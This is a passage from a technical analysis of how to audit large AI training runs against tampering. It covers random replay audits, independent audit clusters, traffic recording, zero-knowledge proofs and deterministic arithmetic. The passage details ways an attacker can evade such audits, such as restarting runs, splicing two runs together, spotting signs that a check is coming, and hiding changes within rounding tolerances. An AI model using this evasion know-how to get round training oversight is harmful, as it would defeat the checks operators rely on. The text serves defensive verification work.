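An attacker who needs the draw to miss a single corrupted step will nearly always succeed on the first full training run. Liu and Sharma remark that the attacker would need about 100 runs, because 1/0.01 = 100, but that is the average number of runs until the draw selects a particular step. The figure of 100 is right only for an attacker who needs the draw to miss all of about 459 corrupted steps.

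Even then, the attacker may not have to repeat whole runs. If they learn the draw after every step and can go back one step without leaving a trace, they can undo any corrupted step that the draw selects and try again. Each corrupted step takes 1/(1 − *q*) attempts on average, so 459 of them require fewer than five repeated steps in total.

The protection therefore comes from limiting the attacker's attempts. Liu and Sharma's verifier registers one attempt for each run's identifier and rejects a run that stops early. This works only if the attacker can't freely obtain new identifiers. Rejecting stopped runs is also too strict for the largest runs, which can crash every few hours. A more practical rule would let a run resume from its last checkpoint but keep all the earlier commitments and draws. If honest machines reproduce their results exactly, a repeated step must produce the same fingerprint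 as before, so a different one is a reason to investigate.

The auditor can also count the failures. In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, a public ledger keeps every submitted attempt with its verdict, so the auditor can tell a run that passes after nine rejections from one that passes the first time. For an operator who audits their own workers, it is simpler to keep the draw secret until the replay is finished, so that the attacker doesn't know whether a restart is necessary.

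In open groups, a banned attacker can try again under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore put newcomers on probation. A newcomer's gradients do not count until randomly chosen workers have approved a set number of them, and a single missing or false gradient leads to a ban. An attacker must therefore do real computing work for each new identity.

### Signs that a check is coming

A secret draw is of little use if the attacker can recognise a check by other means. Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling*, the documentation of a network that pays participants to run AI tasks, describes two possible clues, fees and timing. Checks involve sending additional tasks, which could have different fees, so the network charges the same fee for every task and refunds the extra amount later. Timing is harder to disguise. If an application rarely sends tasks and no second task soon follows the first,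 the participant can guess that the first is not part of a check.

Training clusters could give similar signs. The scheduler might reserve a spare machine before an audited step, or load the assigned batch onto two machines instead of one. If these preparations begin before the worker commits, they reveal the draw. The operator can delay them until the worker has committed or carry them out at every step. Saving the state at every step, as Liu and Sharma do, also prevents the copying from revealing which steps the program will replay.

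Signs that appear after the commitment do no harm, as long as a different machine performs the replay.

### Joining two runs

An attacker can also submit a training history spliced together from two real runs, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls "glue-ing". The attacker trains once on the declared data and once on different data, then submits the early checkpoints of the first run followed by the late checkpoints of the second. Every segment replays correctly except the one that contains the join. If the run has 1,000 segments and the auditor replays ten, the chance of checking that segment is 1%.

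The problem can be even worse if the auditor treats each segment separately, with its own starting and final states. One segment can then end with the first run's parameters and the next can start with the second run's. Both segments replay correctly, so even replaying every segment would not reveal the mismatch between them.

Chained records close this gap. The auditor requires the state at the end of each step to have the same fingerprint as the state at the start of the next, and can check this for the whole run without repeating any training. Liu and Sharma apply this check to the optimizer state and the parameter sketch, and their checking program also verifies that the parameters themselves don't change between steps.

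The attacker can still claim that a single update led from the first run to the second. This keeps the chain intact with only one false step, which a 1% audit will probably miss. But the step's size may reveal it, because two separately trained models usually have very different parameters, so the supposed update would be far larger than those around it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* uses plots of the weight changes to find such steps and replay them. The attacker could spread the change over many smaller false steps, but a random audit would then be likely to check at least one of them.

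The remaining case is a join between runs that are close together. If the second run branches off from the first and trains on a little undeclared data for a few steps, returning to the official record may require only a small jump. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* acknowledges that its defences would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments. The chance of catching this attacker again depends on the audit rate and the number of false steps.

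## Whether the checker can be corrupted along with the worker

Choosing what to replay unpredictably stops an attacker from avoiding the check, but the replay can catch an error only if it can produce a different result from the original. A common-mode failure, in which one cause makes both results wrong in the same way, can defeat full duplication as easily as a random audit.

### What two copies can have in common

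Which attackers can make both copies wrong depends on what the copies share:

| Shared by both copies | Who can make both wrong alike | How |
|---|---|---|
| The same chip or worker | All three attackers, if they hold it | The attacker falsifies both runs |
| The GPU driver | Fleet-wide and checker attackers | The altered driver runs on the second machine too |
| The compiler or mathematics library | Fleet-wide and checker attackers | Both machines carry out the same altered multiplication |
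| The training code | Fleet-wide and checker attackers | Both machines follow the same altered instructions |
| The data and settings | Anyone who can change them before the auditor records them | Both copies start from the same bad inputs |
| The administrator | The checker attacker | One account can alter the worker, the replay and the report |

The weakness in the first row is the easiest to fix. SpareTrain runs both copies on one GPU. Moving the second copy to another worker is enough to defend against an attacker who controls only the first worker, but not against one who controls the whole fleet.

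A checker that runs beside the worker has a similar weakness. Liu and Sharma's checking program replays steps on the trainer's own machines. In practice, its security depends on an obfuscated virtual machine, which they assume the trainer cannot forge or modify. Even if that assumption holds, a mathematics library altered before the run could give the replay the same wrong numbers as the original run.

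Two GPUs of the same model also share a circuit design. A hidden flaw in that design would affect both, but planting one requires access to the manufacturer or its suppliers, which none of the three attackers has. Inspection could easily miss such a flaw. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites researchers who built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, without adding components. The circuit was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

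### When the majority is wrong

Suppose one number in a gradient should be 0.50, but an altered library returns 0.52 on every machine. DMR compares 0.52 with 0.52 and detects no error. TMR gets 0.52 from all three copies, so it accepts the wrong value.

Running more copies on the same fleet doesn't help if the attacker has altered the library on all 1,000 workers. Detection needs *f* + 1 copies, or 1,001 in this case, so at least one has to come from outside the fleet.

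Voting can also discard the only correct result. If the operator adds one clean machine to two altered ones, the results are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.50. A simple comparison would raise an alarm, but TMR adopts 0.52 and treats the clean machine as faulty. An operator who expels workers that lose the vote, as in Gupta and Vaidya's scheme, would remove the one machine that could expose the attack. A mismatch with an independent machine should therefore lead to an investigation, however many other machines agree.

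An attacker who alters a fleet gradually risks detection, because the worker and checker produce different results when only one of them has been altered.

### fast16

A sabotage tool from 2005 seems to have been built with this risk in mind. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes the tool in *fast16* (2026) and dates its core components to at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme.

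SentinelLABS found that the tool looks for particular calculation programs and changes their code in memory. One change inserts a floating-point routine that subtly alters the results by rescaling the values in three arrays. Another component copies the tool to other computers on the network.

SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period to find out which programs the tool targeted. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of the tool's patterns, and these were precision software for fields such as civil engineering and physics. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA 970, PKPM and MOHID, which engineers and scientists used for work such as crash tests, structural analysis and environmental modelling.

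SentinelLABS argues that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, and infers that the malware spread to other systems in a facility to make a different answer less likely. This fits the design well, but the malware could also have spread simply to reach the right computers. The view that the errors were meant to slow research or damage equipment is also an inference. SentinelLABS could not identify all the targeted programs, and it documents no case in which a second machine confirmed a false result.

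It is also uncertain who made the tool. Its name appears in a leaked list of software that operators at the US National Security Agency were instructed to leave alone, which shows that the agency knew of the tool, but not that the agency wrote it. *Fast16 Malware* (2026), a short blog post on Schneier on Security, says that the tool is probably American and that it was deployed against Iran, but the SentinelLABS report doesn't establish either claim.

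fast16 attacked engineering software, but a mathematics library shared by every machine in a training cluster would give an attacker the same advantage. The case also suggests that general hardware tests are a weak defence. The tool altered only programs that matched its patterns, so a standard test of the computer's arithmetic would probably have passed. Repeating the real calculation on a clean machine would have shown the difference.

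### A faithful replay of a bad run

Even a perfectly independent replay of every step cannot show whether the declared inputs (the data, settings and training code) were sound. An attacker could poison the data, raise the learning rate, or edit the code so that it ignores certain examples.

Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between verifying that a model was generated as claimed and verifying that the declared data and code have the required properties. Cankaya makes the same distinction between an accurate computation and a compliant one. Recomputation deals only with the first task, so the second needs other methods, such as code review and data screening.

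The operator can still narrow the gap by approving the inputs in advance. Someone without access to the cluster keeps fingerprints of the approved code, settings and dataset, and the auditor compares each step's inputs with those fingerprints instead of trusting the run's own records. This takes almost no computation, so the auditor can check every step rather than a sample. The check immediately detects an attacker changing the settings partway through the run, but it doesn't detect a bad document or malicious line of code that an attacker got into the approved version.

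The records can help even then. Liu and Sharma's records let a verifier check whether a given piece of data was used in training. If someone later discovers that a document was poisoned, the operator can find out whether the model was trained on it, but the operator cannot use the records to tell which documents are poisoned.

### A separate cluster for audits

The most direct protection against common-mode failure is to replay steps on machines that share as little as possible with the main cluster. How much hardware this takes depends almost entirely on the audit rate. If the audit machines are as fast as the main ones, repeating a fraction *q* of the arithmetic takes a fraction *q* of the hardware. For a run on 16,000 GPUs, with 1,000 workers of 16 GPUs each, the numbers are:

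| What the independent machines repeat | Independent GPUs needed | As a share of the main cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of worker-steps | 16 | 0.1% |
| 1% of worker-steps | 160 | 1% |
| 10% of worker-steps | 1,600 | 10% |
| Every worker-step once (DMR) | 16,000 | 100% |
| Every worker-step twice (TMR) | 32,000 | 200% |

Independently checking a 1% sample therefore takes about 1% more hardware, while independently duplicating the full run takes a second cluster. The operator could instead split the existing cluster in half, with separate software and staff for each half, but that would halve the throughput.

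The difference in cost may be even larger, because trusted hardware costs more to buy and run. Suppose separate suppliers, guards and administrators make each audit GPU five times as expensive as an ordinary one. The 1% sample then adds 5% to the hardware bill, and full duplication adds 500%. It is also far easier to lock up 160 GPUs and limit access to a few trusted people than to do the same with 16,000.

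These figures assume that the audit cluster can start from the exact parameters of the selected step. If every replay has to start from an earlier checkpoint and covers three steps on average, the cluster has to be three times as large. The cluster also needs enough memory for at least one worker's share of the computation, which in this example takes 16 GPUs, even at an audit rate far below 0.1%.

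If an attacker has altered the arithmetic on every machine in the fleet, replaying a small sample of the work on independent machines is far more effective than duplicating all of it within the fleet. If the altered library affects every worker in every step, the first replay on a clean machine exposes it, while even 100 million comparisons between altered machines would not. A careful attacker would therefore falsify very few results. If the library falsifies only one worker-step, a 1% audit again has only a 1% chance of catching it.

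### What has to stay separate

The audit cluster has to receive data from the main cluster, and an attacker may try to send malicious code along with it. The audit cluster should install its driver, libraries and training code from its own copies, and accept only parameters, batches and fingerprints from outside. Cankaya recommends one-way optical links for the incoming requests in a related design. The random choice of what to audit, the comparison and the report also have to stay outside the attacker's reach. A missing report should count as a failed check, because suppressing a result is easier than forging one.

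The audit cluster can include untrusted machines. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device sends the recorded inputs to a fast, untrusted machine, which repeats the computation. The trusted device then compares the new result with the one the worker claimed. It withholds the claimed result from the fast machine because a corrupted machine could otherwise send that result back without computing anything.

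Withholding the worker's result from the replay machine does not prevent common-mode failure, however. If both machines use the same altered library, they will produce the same wrong number. The untrusted replay machine therefore still needs different software from the worker's.

GOAT and AFTUNE put the checker inside a trusted enclave, but the auditor has to trust the company that designed the processor. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor in this way. A company that already buys all its chips from that vendor may find that trust reasonable.

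### Different chips and different software

An audit cluster that uses the same GPUs as the main cluster but separately built software protects against the fleet-wide attacker as defined here. To protect against hidden flaws in the chip itself, the auditor would need GPUs of another design, preferably from another manufacturer. At a 1% audit rate, that means buying a small number of unfamiliar machines instead of thousands.

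The main difficulty is that different chips, and even different versions of the same library, often round differently, so two machines can produce different results even when neither has been tampered with. The auditor then has to either allow a tolerance, which leaves room for small alterations, or make one machine reproduce the other's arithmetic exactly.

Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independence either, since both may use the same open-source compiler or subcontractor. Cankaya notes that cross-checks are secure only if the devices do not share vulnerabilities, which requires independently sourced parts and little common code. An earlier research system was meant to compare results from physically diverse processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip.

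### When the two sides distrust each other

A company that audits its own workers can choose a checker it trusts. Choosing one is harder when a government wants to check training in another country, because the auditor fears a rigged replay and the developer fears that the replay will leak its model and data.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, consider replaying part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order". Yonadav Shavit had earlier proposed a neutral, jointly trusted cluster because cryptographic proofs were too inefficient for training at this scale, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Baker and colleagues also rely on small clusters that both sides can physically secure, and list building them among the open challenges. The amount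 of hardware is again modest, because the cluster only has to replay a sample, and the main difficulty is convincing both sides that nobody has tampered with it.

Cankaya's design would avoid joint trust altogether. The developer, the auditor and a third party each provide a small cluster, with different hardware, software and suppliers. All three clusters receive the same inputs inside a guarded, isolated room in the developer's data centre, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. Unlike in TMR, two clusters cannot outvote the third, so a false "match" requires all three to be wrong in the same way. Any disagreement leads to an investigation.

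Nobody has built this system, but Cankaya estimates that the equipment could fit into as few as three server racks. Cankaya's goal is for the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. If each of the three clusters could replay 1% of the run, together they would cost about 3% as much as the main cluster, which is above the ideal but far less than one independent duplicate would cost.

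### Recording the traffic

A replay is only as reliable as the record it starts from, and an attacker who can corrupt the checker may also be able to falsify that record. One remedy is to record the traffic on the network cables instead of relying on the machines' own reports.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that fingerprints everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer stores the data, and the auditor receives only the fingerprints. Later the auditor picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data for a check in a separate, secure cluster. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random picks have a 96% chance of revealing it.

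Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let each side observe what the other's equipment sends. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. They have not yet tested the design in hardware.

This device is poorly placed to detect sabotage inside a training run, however, because it monitors only the data centre's connections to the outside, and workers exchange their gradients within the data centre. The internal network is much harder to cover because it carries far more data. Cankaya expects that taps there would have to record a random sample.

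A complete record would establish what each worker sent. A worker could no longer commit to a true gradient for the auditor and send a false one to the others, and an attacker who controls the logging software could not alter the history before a replay. Even a complete record would not show whether a gradient is correct, because the tap fingerprints true and false gradients in the same way.

### Proofs instead of replays

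A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need for a trusted replay machine. This short piece of data lets a verifier confirm that a computation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The verifier can check the proof on any computer it trusts, with far less arithmetic than a replay. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof can certify that every training update used the committed data and weights.

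Producing the proof is the difficult part. According to Cankaya, the system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes that GPU less than a second. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the overhead for the largest models as still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That assessment applies to finished models, for which proofs are easier to produce than for training.

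Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that random sampling can make proofs of training affordable. Their proposed protocol works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's specification, the dataset and the starting parameters.
2. During training, the GPUs fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and independent devices fingerprint the traffic between servers.
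3. Once these fingerprints are fixed, the auditor selects steps, operations and individual numbers at random.
4. The developer repeats the selected work and proves that the selected numbers follow from the committed inputs.

The proof checks each selected number against the rules of floating-point arithmetic rather than against a second machine's answer. If every GPU ran the same altered library, their numbers would match each other but still fail the check. Without the traffic record, a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a computation that never took place.

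The estimated overhead is 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which replay audits also need. The proofs would cost about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget, but they cover very little of the run. The auditor would check ten of 100,000 steps in full (0.01%) and make about 10,600 additional challenges to single operations or layers.

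Proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000. Running or replaying the step costs about $1,000 (a $100 million run divided by 100,000 steps). Full proofs for 1% of the steps would therefore cost about $14 million, compared with $1 million for replaying them on a trusted cluster. The proofs may cost even more, because the estimate assumes 2,048 tokens and a real batch contains millions.

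An exact replay takes less compute than the proof and is also more thorough, because it is certain to catch even a single altered number in the step it repeats. The proof checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in each large matrix. If an attacker has altered at least 1% of the matrix, the chance of missing it is at most about 10⁻²⁰. But one of these matrices has about 34 million entries, and if the attacker alters only one of them, the proof has a 0.014% chance of catching it there, unless the error shows up in another check.

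Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is that nobody has yet proved a backward pass in a GPU's own number formats, even for a model of a million parameters. They warn that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. For an operator who has no secrets to keep from the auditor, a small trusted cluster is the better choice for now.

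*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes another kind of proof, which skips the training steps and shows only that the finished model reaches a stated loss on given text. The computation it needs does not grow with the length of the run, but a model with a hidden backdoor can have the same loss as a clean one and so pass.

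## Whether an honest replay can reproduce a training step exactly

Two honest machines can start from the same parameters, batch and random seed, run the same code, and still produce gradients that differ in their last digits. An audit that requires an exact match would count these differences as errors, so the auditor has to either eliminate them or tolerate them.

### Why honest machines disagree

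Floating-point formats keep only a limited number of digits, so a computer rounds after almost every operation, and the order of additions affects the result. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in a 32-bit format, which holds about seven significant digits:

- (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to 10⁸ and the small number disappears.
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

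A GPU divides a long sum among many processing units. In the fastest method, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so small delays can change the order of addition from one run to the next, even on the same chip. When Qiang and colleagues repeated the same backward pass through attention ten times, the largest difference in the gradients averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

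Different types of chips can also produce different results for other reasons. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that hardware can compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding or two, and that compilers choose differently for different chips. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The chips' random-number generators also produce different sequences from the same seed. A machine can therefore repeat its own results exactly and still fail to match the results of another type of machine.

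### What an attacker can hide within a tolerance

The simplest response is to accept a replay if every number lies within some tolerance of the recorded one. An attacker who keeps every change within the tolerance then cannot be caught, even if the auditor replays every step.

Changes that an attacker makes within the tolerance can affect the model more than rounding errors of the same size. Suppose the tolerance lets each of *N* numbers be off by ε. Rounding errors are random in direction and mostly cancel, so their combined effect on one of the model's outputs grows roughly as ε√*N*. An attacker can choose the direction of every change so that their combined effect grows as ε*N*. For a million numbers, the attacker's effect is about 1,000 times as large, and the attacker can repeat it at every step.

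Choosing a good tolerance is also hard. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *OpGuard* that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be acceptable in a model's raw outputs but indicate a serious bug in a loss or a normalisation constant. They tested their system on 20 real faults in training runs at ByteDance. When they switched off the controls that make runs repeatable and compared results within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the system located only 10 of the faults as precisely as it had with the controls on. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, it located seven that precisely.

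In *proof of learning*, a scheme from 2021, a verifier repeats parts of a training run and accepts checkpoints that are close enough to its own results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites later research showing that a dishonest trainer can forge these checkpoints by exploiting the tolerance allowed for hardware differences.

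### Exact replay on identical machines

A worker and a replay machine with the same type of GPU and the same software can produce identical results by always adding numbers in the same order. According to Qiang and colleagues, this usually slows matrix multiplication very little. The order varies only when a GPU splits a single sum among several groups of threads, and large training batches keep the chip busy without such splitting.

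The backward pass through attention is harder to reproduce exactly. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, many processing units contribute to the same gradient. Fixing the order in which their contributions are added makes the units wait for one another, which reduces the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. DASH schedules the units to contribute to different parts of the gradient at any given time. With four units and four parts, the first unit takes the parts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the second in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on. This and a related schedule made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast, and whole layers about 5% faster on average.

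The loss for a whole training step is much smaller than 37.9%. In the worst case, fixing the order makes the backward pass through attention take 1.61 times as long. If that pass normally takes up 15% of a step, overall throughput falls by about 8%, or about 4% if DASH achieves its full speedup. Both figures fall within the 2–10% overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated for their proofs, most of it from making the arithmetic repeatable.

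### Bitwise alignment in production

OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the systems conference OSDI in July 2026, uses exact comparison to find bugs. Its method, *bitwise alignment*, takes two runs that should perform the same computation and finds the first operation whose results differ by even one bit. OpGuard records short fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of operations such as attention and normalisation, so it can compare runs without storing all intermediate results.

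To make the comparison meaningful, OpGuard fixes the random seeds, the data order, the choice of mathematical routines and the order in which machines combine their gradients. When a run starts from a checkpoint, it also restores the state of the random-number generators and the position in the dataset. It deliberately does not control thread timing, since correct code should give the same result whatever the timing.

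One bug had disrupted a run on about a thousand GPUs. Engineers saw an anomaly in the gradient norm after more than 3,000 steps and spent five days looking for the cause. OpGuard cut the diagnosis to about 15 minutes. The cause was a *race condition* in seven-year-old PyTorch code, meaning that threads could interfere with each other if their timing was unlucky. The loss first differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

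ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 processors, and a separate mode that runs during training has identified 21 faulty machines that had passed the vendors' health checks. Exact comparison is therefore practical in real training systems, although maintaining it takes work. Google could exactly repeat PaLM's training from any checkpoint, but Zhou and colleagues say this required careful control of all the hardware and software, and that a single library upgrade can break this repeatability. The separately built software that the previous section recommended for an audit cluster would have to follow the same order of operations as the main cluster.

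An auditor would also have to change two features of OpGuard. When engineers first apply it to a new model, they typically find 2 to 10 harmless differences, for example in unused padding, and write rules to ignore them. An auditor must make sure that the numbers these rules exclude cannot affect training. OpGuard's fingerprints also use XOR, a fast way of combining bits. It offers no protection against deliberate tampering, because flipping the same bit in two numbers leaves a plain XOR unchanged. An audit needs a cryptographic hash instead.

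### Copying the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to let auditors use a different type of GPU from the trainer's. Their method computes each layer in 64-bit precision and then rounds the result to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits, so rounding removes the difference.

Rounding fails to remove the difference between the trainer's and auditor's results when they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With three decimal places, 0.12349 rounds to 0.123 and 0.12351 to 0.124, so a difference of 0.00002 becomes 0.001. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds in the same direction.

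But the auditor should not copy every direction. If the trainer gets 0.12299 and the auditor gets 0.12301, both round to 0.123, but the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. Copying "up" would change the auditor's result to 0.124. The trainer avoids this by logging "ignore" whenever its result is far enough from a rounding boundary.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models when training the image classifier ResNet-50 and fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log was about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and about 96 for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Computing in higher precision would probably slow large runs more than it slowed these, because large runs use 16-bit or smaller formats, which GPUs process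 much faster.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If *n* results lie close enough to a boundary to round either way, the trainer can choose among up to 2ⁿ outcomes that the auditor will accept. Twenty such results in one step allow up to about a million outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. They also found that hardware differences changed the model much less than shuffling the training data did. Rounding more coarsely reduces the trainer's freedom. In their tests, the auditor needed no corrections when results were rounded to 27 bits instead of 32.

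The 2ⁿ limit depends on the auditor following the log only for results close to a boundary. The paper's correction rule compares rounding directions but doesn't check the distance to the boundary. An auditor who applied it as written could accept a false direction for almost any number, which would bring back a small tolerance on every result. Checking the distance first would prevent this.

### Verde and reproducible operators

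Gensyn, a company that builds systems for training on other people's computers, prevents rounding differences during the calculation, so its auditors need no rounding log. Its RepOps library, introduced in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), adds numbers in the same order on every supported GPU. Compared with standard PyTorch, RepOps increased the time for large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and the time for training a Llama model with about a billion parameters on one GPU by about 60%.

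Verde itself settles disputes. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers and receives the correct result if at least one of them is honest. If two providers disagree, a referee finds the error in two stages:

1. The providers send fingerprints of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, and the providers repeat that part of the run with more frequent checkpoints until only one training step remains.
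2. The providers send fingerprints of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation with matching inputs and different outputs, and repeats only that operation.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers have to repeat less than 6% of the run (1/20 + 1/400 + … = 1/19). The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The procedure still requires at least two complete training runs, but an auditor who finds a mismatch in a random sample could use it to show a third party exactly which operation went wrong.

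Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since used RepOps for a complete pre-training run. They trained OPEN-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 steps on a single device, such as an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same result. This requires every chip to behave like the most limited one, so NVIDIA GPUs also replace tiny numbers with zero. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of machines. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team did a small replay audit by comparing the fingerprints of the repeated steps with those of the original steps.

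Reproducibility across chips slowed the training considerably:

| Machines (8 GPUs each) | Ordinary PyTorch, tokens per second | RepOps, tokens per second | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 85% |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 85% |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 83% |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 81% |

These figures also favour RepOps, because it did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers while PyTorch used 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers on one machine, RepOps was about 12 times slower than PyTorch. The 8-bit arithmetic raised the model's final loss by about 0.2 compared with a 16-bit run.

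At present, making a run reproducible on any chip therefore reduces throughput by more than computing everything twice, which halves throughput on machines that are never idle. The whole run slows down, even if the auditor replays only 1% of it. Unless hidden flaws in the chip are a serious concern, an operator should audit on the same type of GPU, where determinism probably reduces throughput by less than a tenth.

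### Storing the starting state

A replay needs a large starting state. For each parameter, OPEN-1B stores 2 bytes for the value itself and 4 bytes for each of the optimizer's two running averages, or 10 bytes in all. A model with 405 billion parameters would need about 4.1 terabytes in this format, or about 4.9 terabytes if the parameters also took 4 bytes each, as in Arun and colleagues' measurements. The 2-byte parameters alone are enough to check a worker's gradient, and they take up 0.8 terabytes.

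Keeping the 4.1-terabyte state from each of 100,000 steps would take about 405 petabytes of storage. Saving it every 100 steps, as Donaghy and colleagues do for OPEN-1B, reduces this to about 4 petabytes. The operator can delete states once the random draw has not selected them for audit, but will then have fewer checkpoints to return to if an alarm is raised late.

With a checkpoint every *K* steps, an auditor has to replay about *K*/2 extra steps to reach a randomly drawn one, so even a small audit can take a lot of computation. Suppose *K* is 100 and the auditor draws each step with a probability of 1%. A step needs replaying if the auditor draws it or any later step before the next checkpoint. The probability of this is 1% for the last step of the interval and 63% for the first, and it averages 37%, so auditing 1% of the steps means repeating more than a third of the run.

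Replaying complete intervals avoids this waste, but the auditor then catches or misses all the corrupted steps in an interval together. The next table compares three audits of a 100,000-step run in which the attacker has corrupted 100 steps. Each audit replays about 1% of the run. The second audit samples 20 single steps and replays each from the previous checkpoint. The third requires a saved state for every step.

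| Where the 100 corrupted steps are | 1% of whole intervals | 20 single steps, replayed from checkpoints | 1% of single steps, every state saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 100 intervals, at random positions | 63% | 65% | 63% |
| One in each of 100 intervals, always the last step | 63% | 2% | 63% |
| All in one interval | 1% | 2% | 63% |

Auditing single steps drawn at random works poorly when checkpoints are sparse and the attacker knows the scheme. The replays often cover the start of the interval between two checkpoints but rarely the end, so the attacker can tamper just before each checkpoint. Replaying whole intervals avoids this weakness, but an attacker can still put all the corrupted steps into one interval.

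Shorter intervals reduce the benefit of clustering. With checkpoints every 10 steps, 100 corrupted steps must occupy at least 10 intervals, and replaying 1% of the intervals has a 9.6% chance of catching them. Saving checkpoints this often takes ten times as much storage as saving every 100 steps, or about 40 petabytes if the operator keeps every checkpoint.

### Saving the state at every step

Saving every state would remove the advantage of clustering, but copying so much data usually slows training, as Liu and Sharma also found. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that conventional checkpointing at every step would lengthen each step of a Llama 3 405B run by 28%, reducing throughput by 22%.

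The Checkmate system maintains a second copy of the training state on ordinary CPU machines, without copying it from the GPUs. The workers already send their combined gradients over the network, and Checkmate has the network switches send a copy to these "shadow" machines, which apply the same update to their own copy of the model after every step. They don't need GPUs because applying the update takes little computation compared with computing the gradients.

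In tests with 12 GPU machines, up to 4 shadow machines and models of up to 13 billion parameters, Checkmate saved the state at every step with almost no loss of throughput. For the 405-billion-parameter run, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that Checkmate would need 166,000 machine-hours on CPU machines, or about 128 machines for 54 days. It would also add less than 0.8% to the network equipment.

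Bhardwaj and colleagues designed Checkmate for crash recovery, so it would need some changes to be used for audits. The shadow machines hold only the current state, and they would have to keep the previous state until the random draw determined whether to replay the step. The researchers compared the shadow state with the original to eight decimal places, but an exact audit requires every bit to match. Large runs also commonly use training methods that divide the parameters and optimizer state among the workers, and the researchers have not fully adapted Checkmate to these methods.

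An auditor could also compare the shadow machines' parameters with those on the GPUs. Because the shadow machines compute every update themselves, this would reveal an attacker who altered the update after the workers had combined their gradients. The comparison would not reveal a false gradient, because the shadow machines would apply the same gradient.

### Mismatches that do not recur

Even when honest machines normally agree exactly, a mismatch may come from a hardware fault rather than tampering. Retesting the suspect machine rarely reveals the cause, because a faulty machine and a sabotaged one can both compute correctly the second time. Lei and colleagues traced one faulty GPU's errors to its matrix multiplication routine and estimated that the routine failed about twice in a billion runs. At that rate, a million repetitions would have a 0.2% chance of reproducing the error, and a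 50% chance would require about 350 million repetitions.

Waiting for the fault to return may not settle the question quickly either. In production, faults recurred on the same GPU after intervals ranging from seconds to days. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later. Some faults also appeared only when the input numbers fell within a certain range, so a standard test could miss them no matter how often it ran.

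Software can also cause mismatches. Lei and colleagues found one case in which the training framework read invalid data and then wrote outside its assigned memory. The race condition that Zhou and colleagues found would also make an honest replay disagree with the record. The replay machine itself may be faulty, so an auditor should first repeat the step on a third machine that the attacker doesn't control, to find out which of the two results was wrong.

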